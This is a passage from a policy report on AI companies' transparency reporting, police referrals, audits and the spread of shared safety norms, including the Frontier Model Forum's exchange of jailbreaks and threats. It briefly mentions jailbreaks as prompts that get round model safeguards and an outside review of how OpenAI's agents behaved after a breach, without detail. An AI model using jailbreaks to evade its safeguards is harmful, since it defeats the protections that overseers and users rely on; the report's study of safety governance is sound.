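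Even with a fixed template, two companies' figures may not mean the same thing. OpenAI sometimes warns users before it takes further action, and it counts those warnings as suspensions of service. If it warned 900 people and suspended 100, it would report 1,000 suspensions. A company that took the same actions but didn't count warnings would report 100.

Averages can also mislead. For each broad category of complaint, OpenAI takes the median response time in each subcategory and reports the median of those medians, without adjusting for the number of complaints in each. Suppose one subcategory has 1,000 complaints with a median response time of one hour, and another has three complaints with a median of 99 hours. The reported figure for the category would be 50 hours, even though all but three of the complaints were in the subcategory with a one-hour median.

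A reported zero may also cover only some types of request. OpenAI reported that it received no orders from EU authorities in 2025, but this counts only legally binding orders under two articles of the Act. European police forces may still have asked for user data in other ways. For those requests, OpenAI refers readers to its separate reports on government requests.

The reports may also cover different periods and products. OpenAI's covers the whole of 2025 for ChatGPT, its search feature, the catalogue of customised chatbots, a developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. Anthropic's covers eight months and only parts of Claude.ai. OpenAI warns that its data may not be directly comparable with other services'.

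The Act's templates are therefore a good model for how to ask a question, but they mainly cover removing content and restricting accounts. OpenAI's letter does not describe a field for the number of users OpenAI reported to the police on its own initiative.

### A method for comparing answers

Researchers do not have to wait for a government to design a better form. They can compare what companies have already published by following six steps:

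1. Fix the question, the period and the product. "Do you work with the police?" is too vague. "On 1 December 2026, what would make you report a ChatGPT user to the police unasked?" has a definite answer.
2. Define the categories before reading the answers. Researchers have to decide, for example, whether a warning counts as a suspension, and whether a report to NCMEC, which is a non-profit organisation, counts as notifying an authority.
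3. State which document prevails. A sensible rule is that a specific document overrides a general one, and the general one fills any gaps. Because this choice reversed some of Cheon and colleagues' findings about OpenAI, researchers should also try the opposite rule and mark every answer that changes.
4. Separate "no", "not stated" and "does not apply".
5. Have two people classify the answers independently, and publish how often they agreed before they discussed their differences.
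6. Send each company its entries and let it correct errors by pointing to a document that was public on the chosen date. Save a dated copy of every page.

The fourth step prevents the most common unfair comparison. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has no policy of notifying the authorities about a model that exceeds its own risk limit, which is a "no". The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded "No information found" for Google DeepMind's framework for reporting serious incidents, which is "not stated". Google DeepMind may have had an excellent private procedure or none. Giving both companies a zero would penalise OpenAI for answering and hide that researchers knew less about Google DeepMind.

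The fifth step requires care because two people can agree often without being reliable. If each marked a random 90% of the answers "not stated", they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so actual agreement of 85% would be barely better than chance.

Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it would be (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

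Companies given the chance to correct errors may also use it to announce new policies. Something similar helped to raise scores in the 2024 transparency index. New information is welcome, but it belongs in the next edition. Otherwise, a company that answers researchers' emails promptly will seem to have been more open all along.

### One question for three companies

The table below applies the first four steps to one question: "What makes you notify an authority unasked, and how fast?" It covers one developer, one cloud provider and one chip maker, and separates what each company says from what the law requires. "Not stated" means the documents used for that company contain no answer.

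| | OpenAI (developer) | Microsoft (cloud provider) | Nvidia (chip maker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | ChatGPT | AI models hosted on Azure | Data-centre AI chips |
| Main document | Safety notice, April 2026 | Company-wide questions and answers on government requests | Jensen Huang's Senate testimony, December 2026 |
| What prompts a voluntary report about a customer? | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | An emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, or a crime against Microsoft, its staff or its customers | Not stated |
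| How fast? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| What does it say about reports the law requires? | It will report incidents "within the required deadlines" | It discloses incidents "when required" | It maintains that it has complied with export controls |
| What are its main legal duties to report? | Child abuse material, as soon as reasonably possible; critical safety incidents in California, within 15 days | Child abuse material, as soon as reasonably possible; in the EU, suspected crimes that threaten life or safety, promptly | Important changes to what it told the export authorities; anything its export licences require |
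| How many voluntary reports has it disclosed? | Over 200 in July–September 2026 | No figure | No figure |

None of the three gives a time limit for a voluntary report. For a threat of violence, this is perhaps the most important omission in the table, since a report that arrives after the attack does little to help the victims. A company could publish how long its staff usually take to report a threat after it is first flagged, even if it reasonably refuses to promise that it will report every threat within an hour of a user typing it. OpenAI already gives users a similar figure, saying that it aims to review possible alerts to a trusted contact within an hour.

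Two of the entries depend heavily on which document applies. OpenAI's trigger would be much broader if its privacy policy overrode its safety notice. Microsoft's Azure documentation does not mention the police, so its entry relies on the company-wide document. If that document does not cover Azure, the entry should be "not stated".

Microsoft's answer of "when required" comes from its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which is more than a year older than the testimony in the next column. Microsoft filed a new report in October 2026, and a researcher using this method for a published comparison should take the answer from the newer report.

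The fairest comparisons are between companies that can see the same things, such as OpenAI with Anthropic, Microsoft with AWS, and Nvidia with AMD. It would therefore be a mistake to rank the three companies in this table against each other. Nvidia does not see what people type to a chatbot, so it is not at fault for saying nothing about violent users. It does have information about suspicious buyers, and should say what would make it report a buyer.

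The table also shows that adding a few specific questions to a questionnaire would get better answers. The OECD asks how companies share information "with others". It could instead ask what prompts a report to an authority, who makes the decision, how long it usually takes and how many reports the company made in the past year. Small companies with no reports could quickly answer "none".

### Checking that the answers are true

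A well-designed table can still contain false answers, or true ones that mislead. For example, Amazon sent over a million child abuse reports in 2025, but the great majority came from its AI training data, and the police could not act on those.

The easiest way to check a company's figures is to ask the recipients of its reports. NCMEC knows how many reports each company sent, and the police know about the referrals they received. If OpenAI said it had made 200 referrals and the authorities could find only 120, the difference would need explaining. It might be innocent, because one referral can concern several users or go to several agencies. This check cannot reveal cases that a company should have reported but did not.

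An auditor with access to a company's records could look for those. Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Until then, companies could at least say which of their answers someone has already checked. Bogen and colleagues recommend that OECD reports include who carried out any audit, when, and what they found.

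OpenAI wrote in its OECD report that an outside firm audits its security at least once a year. Those audits are useful evidence of how well OpenAI protects its systems, but not of whether it follows its own rules on calling the police. Readers need to know what an audit covered before they rely on it.

An auditor's findings also depend on which cases the auditor examines. If an auditor checked 60 randomly chosen referrals and found that all of them met the company's published threshold, the true share of improper referrals could still be as high as about 5%. Missed cases are harder to find because they are rare. Suppose one in every 1,000 accounts that staff reviewed but did not refer should have gone to the police. A random sample of 300 reviewed but unreferred accounts would contain no missed cases about 74% of the time.

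Auditors would do better to focus on the accounts that staff rated most dangerous but decided not to report. Such a sample might well have included the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, because OpenAI's staff had reviewed and banned it. Auditors could also compare the time of each flag with the time of any call to the police, which would fill in the table row that all three companies left blank.

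Outside assessors who work inside a company for a while can learn things an annual audit may miss. They can talk to staff, follow a case as it develops and find out whether managers overrule reviewers. OpenAI has given outside assessors some such access. In its OECD report, it named METR, Apollo Research and the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes among those that had tested its models. After the Hugging Face breach, it let METR and Redwood Research examine how its agents had behaved.

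The terms of assessors' access affect what they can establish and how far readers can trust their findings. METR and Redwood Research, for example, accepted limits that kept their report from settling whether OpenAI should have noticed the problem sooner. If a company can end assessors' access whenever it likes, they also depend on its goodwill and have a reason to soften their criticism. Their findings would be much easier to trust if a contract guaranteed their access for a fixed period, let them choose which cases to examine, and allowed the company to remove only private or dangerous details from their report.

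## How do separate company practices become shared norms?

One company's practice can become an industry norm when rivals copy it, companies agree on it in an industry body, a large customer or an insurer insists on it, a technical standard includes it, or a law requires it. The best-documented case is the safety framework, which went from one company's policy to a legal requirement in under two and a half years.

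### How safety frameworks spread

The research organisation METR introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. By August 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had detailed frameworks, and METR found that the three had much in common. OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably borrowed from Anthropic, METR or both.

Most other developers published a framework only after promising to. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more signed later. By December 2025, 12 companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which also lists the signatories that had not. METR could draw up that list because the promise was specific.

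Legislators then copied the practice. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that covers their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the EU's code of practice asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers. Such rules are fairly easy to follow because the biggest companies already do much of what they require. But the rules also have the same main gap as the companies' frameworks, which hardly cover fraud or threats.

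Threat reports may have spread among AI developers by imitation alone. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists OpenAI's reports back to February 2024, and Anthropic was publishing its own by the spring of 2025. This order is consistent with Anthropic imitating OpenAI, but both could have been following security companies, which had published similar reports about hackers for years.

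### What the frameworks have in common

METR counted how many of the 12 frameworks included each of nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
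| A schedule for testing models | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The companies agree most on broad headings and least on commitments that could force them to give up a product. Even where twelve companies share a heading, the count overstates their agreement because their commitments differ. Under accountability, for example, Anthropic promised a review by an outside party about once a year, while Magic, a small developer of coding models, promised quarterly reports to its own board.

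Notifying authorities is not one of the nine elements. In METR's excerpts on accountability, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI mention alerting a government or the police about a danger. Anthropic has since dropped its promise, and the other two never made a firm one. The frameworks also lack a shared approach to ordinary abuse. Nearly all of them cover biological or chemical weapons, but in METR's summary only Cohere's names child sexual exploitation.

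### Customers, insurers and technical standards

Large customers can spread a practice by writing it into contracts, but customers of AI models often ask for less monitoring. Some want the developer to keep no prompts, and the Dutch bank that doesn't let its staff use Claude on Azure objects to where its data may go. Suppliers can also spread a practice by setting conditions. Anthropic made prompt-sharing a condition of offering Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud, and other developers could demand the same.

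Insurers have changed corporate behaviour before, for example by requiring multi-factor login for cover against hacking. There is little sign yet that they are doing the same for AI abuse. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits may give them a reason to ask developers about their criteria for calling the police. However, an insurer that expected to pay for missed attacks but not for false alarms would push developers to report too many people.

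Technical standards are also at an early stage. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), the director of the Frontier Model Forum told Congress about a project at INCITS, an American standards body, to standardise how developers manage the distinctive risks of frontier AI. A standard is useful if an auditor can test a company against it, which is rarely possible with a principle. Smaller technical agreements can matter as much. For example, companies can match known child abuse images across services only because they use compatible digital fingerprints.

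### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It is an industry-supported non-profit with a policy against lobbying. By June 2026 it had allocated more than $10 million to research and testing on AI security, according to Meserole.

Its main contribution to shared practice is an agreement to exchange information, which all the members had signed by March 2025. It took the Forum, its members and their lawyers about a year to define what they could share, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

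- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards;
- threats, meaning attempts to break into a model or tamper with it, including who is behind them and how they work;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or hacking.

Frontier Model Forum members may use information they receive from each other only for nine purposes, all related to safety and security, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). For example, if Anthropic found a prompt that made most chatbots explain how to grow a dangerous virus, it could send the prompt to the other five members. OpenAI could then use it to test and repair its own models, but not to build a better product for biologists.

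Frontier Model Forum members have shared collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They have also used their information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for questions that could serve either legitimate science or an attack. The Forum publishes briefs and technical reports on its website, but keeps the jailbreaks and threat intelligence private because attackers could use them.

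That is a good reason to withhold a jailbreak, but not the number of jailbreaks members shared or fixed. In May 2026 the Forum wrote that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it gave no example or number, so outsiders can't tell how much members use the channel.

The agreement also leaves out most of the abuse that developers see. Its three categories don't clearly cover a warning about a violent user who moves to another company's model, as OpenAI says the Tumbler Ridge attacker planned to do. The agreement doesn't cover cloud customers who hide their identity or buyers who divert chips, although Amazon, Google and Microsoft are large cloud providers. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers and is exploring what it could share with governments.

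In its May brief, the Forum also argued that the law should require reports only of precisely defined incidents, and that companies should share information about near misses voluntarily. It warned that companies would share less if sharing could trigger a legal duty to report. That is plausible, but it also suits the Forum's members, because regulators might never hear about the near misses.

Aviation offers a model for sharing safety information. American pilots can report near misses in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA then publishes the reports without names. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a voluntary reporting system for AI incidents, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

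### Lantern: sharing signals about child abusers

Technology companies already run a larger information exchange, called Lantern, to fight online child abuse. The Tech Coalition, an industry body that works on the problem, launched it in November 2023 with members including Discord, Google, Meta, Roblox and Snap. A company that catches someone breaking its child safety rules can share "signals" with the others, such as an email address, a username or the fingerprint of an image. A signal is a lead rather than proof, so each company that receives one checks its own records and applies its own rules before it bans or reports anyone.

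In a trial before Lantern launched, the file-storage company Mega shared web addresses it had found being used for abuse material. Meta investigated them and removed more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram profiles, pages and accounts. According to the Tech Coalition, companies had put about 768,000 signals into Lantern by the end of 2023 and acted against about 31,000 accounts that year. The total passed one million signals in 2024. These figures do not show how many abusers Lantern caught, because one person can have several accounts and produce many signals. They do show that companies are using Lantern, while the Forum's updates provide no similar evidence for its own exchange.

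Lantern benefits from a level of agreement among companies that would be hard to reproduce for other kinds of abuse. Child abuse images are illegal almost everywhere, so companies rarely disagree about whether an image is a problem. They would disagree much more often about an angry message or a question about toxins. Fraud is probably the best candidate for a similar exchange, because scammers reuse payment cards, phone numbers and websites, and WhatsApp has already given OpenAI useful leads about scammers.

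### A standards body for frontier AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want to set shared standards as well as share information. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The three companies hope to launch the body, called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

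The AI companies' model is FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But the law requires most brokers to join FINRA, FINRA can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. The AI companies plan to start without government oversight and have not explained how they would punish a member that broke the rules.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic initially wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an order to create a joint body, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, according to 李 in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. The article adds that Meta and many open-weight developers would probably escape the first round of evaluations. It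 also reports that some people in the industry fear the companies' planned safety organization could make it hard for some competitors, especially open-weight developers, to help set the standards.

The government has since become more forceful. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Three bills before Congress would create a regulator within the Commerce Department. If one passes, the companies' own standards could become the starting point for the official ones.

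### Competition law

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) bars rivals from agreeing to restrict competition. Sharing a jailbreak with a rival probably doesn't violate it, but agreeing to delay new models might, because that could look like a cartel limiting supply. Company lawyers are therefore cautious about both.

Meserole testified that Forum members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. They had not discussed how to counter it, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Companies had also worried that sharing information on hackers could break antitrust law until 2014, when US competition authorities said the law should not be an obstacle. Congress wrote that protection into law the next year, partly because the authorities'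 statement could not stop private lawsuits.

A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would do something similar for AI. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information about six kinds of serious risk, including theft by hostile states, help with weapons and loss of control over a model. Companies could also agree to delay a model if they notified the Justice Department first. A company that relied on this protection would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons.

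That test could be hard to meet in the cases the bill's sponsors emphasise. Stopping distillation protects national security, but it also protects a developer's revenue, and a rival could dispute in court which mattered more. The bill would also do little for companies that want to share information about ordinary fraudsters or violent users, who rarely fall under any of the six risks.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the big AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The Just Security article defends the bill, but its authors advised the sponsors on it and are not neutral. The case for protecting information sharing is much stronger than the case for protecting joint delays, because sharing details of a jailbreak doesn't hurt customers, while a joint delay may leave them with fewer or more expensive products. The bill would also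 keep companies' notices to the Justice Department secret, so the public might not learn why a model was delayed. Publishing a short summary of each notice would make abuse of the exemption easier to spot.

### Privacy law and shared mistakes

Where the Stored Communications Act applies, it generally lets a company share a user's account details with another company, but not the contents of the user's messages. European data protection law requires a legal basis for sharing either. Companies can reduce these legal obstacles by sharing less, for example by exchanging hashed prompts to fight distillation. A company could then check whether it has received the same prompt without seeing the other company's text. Matching hashes works well against automated copying but badly against a person who rewords a request, because changing one letter usually produces a different hash.

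Sharing can also multiply mistakes. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026. If it had sent every ban to five other developers and they had automatically copied the bans, each of those users might have had to win six appeals instead of one. Lantern's rule that each company must investigate for itself prevents much of this. Companies could also wait until the appeal period ends before sharing a signal, unless someone is in danger, and withdraw the signal if an appeal succeeds.

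### Vague promises and weak ones

Companies agree most easily on principles that require no specific action. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for "responsible development" of AI, according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. A chip maker and a chatbot developer can both sign such principles because each can decide what they mean in practice. Broad principles can still be a useful start. The Seoul commitments were also broad, but they included one task with a deadline.

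Precise promises have a different weakness. The most reluctant company can set the level for everyone. Suppose six developers are willing to report an imminent threat to the police within 1, 2, 4, 12, 24 and 72 hours of confirming it, respectively. The shortest limit all six would accept is 72 hours, and the fastest company might then take longer to report. They could avoid this by agreeing on how to measure the delay and publishing their own figures, much as the OECD asks companies the same questions without prescribing the answers. This would make the slowest company explain its delay without giving the fastest a reason to slow down.

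### Promises that companies take back

Companies can drop a voluntary norm when they no longer want to keep it. Anthropic's framework originally committed it to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but the company dropped that commitment in February 2026. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that one company could not meet some of the strictest requirements alone. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

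The reasoning is coherent, but Anthropic could have reasoned the same way in 2023, when it made the promise. By the time the framework was withdrawn, other companies and governments had treated it as a model, so the withdrawal weakened more than one company's policy. A promise that is hard for one company to keep alone is unlikely to survive strong competition unless rivals take on the same burden, voluntarily or by law. Companies can drop easier promises too, as Anthropic did in the same rewrite with its promise to notify the US government.

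SB 53 deals with part of this problem. A large developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies could adopt the same rule for promises the law does not cover, such as those about when they will call the police.

### Candidate norms

AI developers already share several practices that others could adopt. For cloud providers and chip makers, most candidates for shared norms come from governments and legislators.

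| Company | Candidate norm | Status | Who does it, requires it or proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Publish a safety framework | Already common | 12 companies by December 2025; California also requires it of large developers |
| AI developer | Publish threat reports | Practised by some | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft |
| AI developer | Count bans and successful appeals | Practised by some | Anthropic |
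| AI developer | Count proactive referrals to the police | Practised by some | OpenAI, for one quarter so far |
| AI developer | Publish which facts decide a referral, and tell the user afterwards | Only proposed | Cheon and colleagues |
| AI developer | Report serious incidents to a government | Required somewhere by law | California and the EU |
| AI developer | Report incidents that reveal new risks, even if nobody was hurt | Only proposed | Arnold and Llerena |
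| AI developer | Notify the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold | Only proposed | Future of Life Institute, in its advice to OpenAI |
| AI developer | Undergo a yearly independent audit | Required somewhere by law | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Cloud provider | Run automated abuse checks on hosted models | Already common | AWS, Microsoft and Google |
| Cloud provider | Share prompts with the model's developer | Practised by some | Google Cloud, for certain Claude models |
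| Cloud provider | Report suspected crimes that threaten life | Required somewhere by law | The EU, for hosting services |
| Cloud provider | Investigate who owns customers that rent advanced chips | Required somewhere by law | The United States, for certain data centres |
| Cloud provider | Verify the identity of all foreign customers | Only proposed | US Commerce Department, in 2024 |
| Cloud provider | Report suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries | Only proposed | Sponsors of the Cloud Security Act |
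| Chip maker | Screen buyers for signs of diversion | Practised by some | Nvidia; the US export authorities recommend it |
| Chip maker | Correct important statements made to the export authorities | Required somewhere by law | The United States |
| Chip maker | Offer customers optional monitoring software | Practised by some | Nvidia |
| Chip maker | Make exported AI chips verifiable after sale | Only proposed | Sponsors of the Chip Security Act |
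| Chip maker | Report suspected diversion to the government | Only proposed, as a general duty | Sponsors of the Chip Security Act, and FDD Action |
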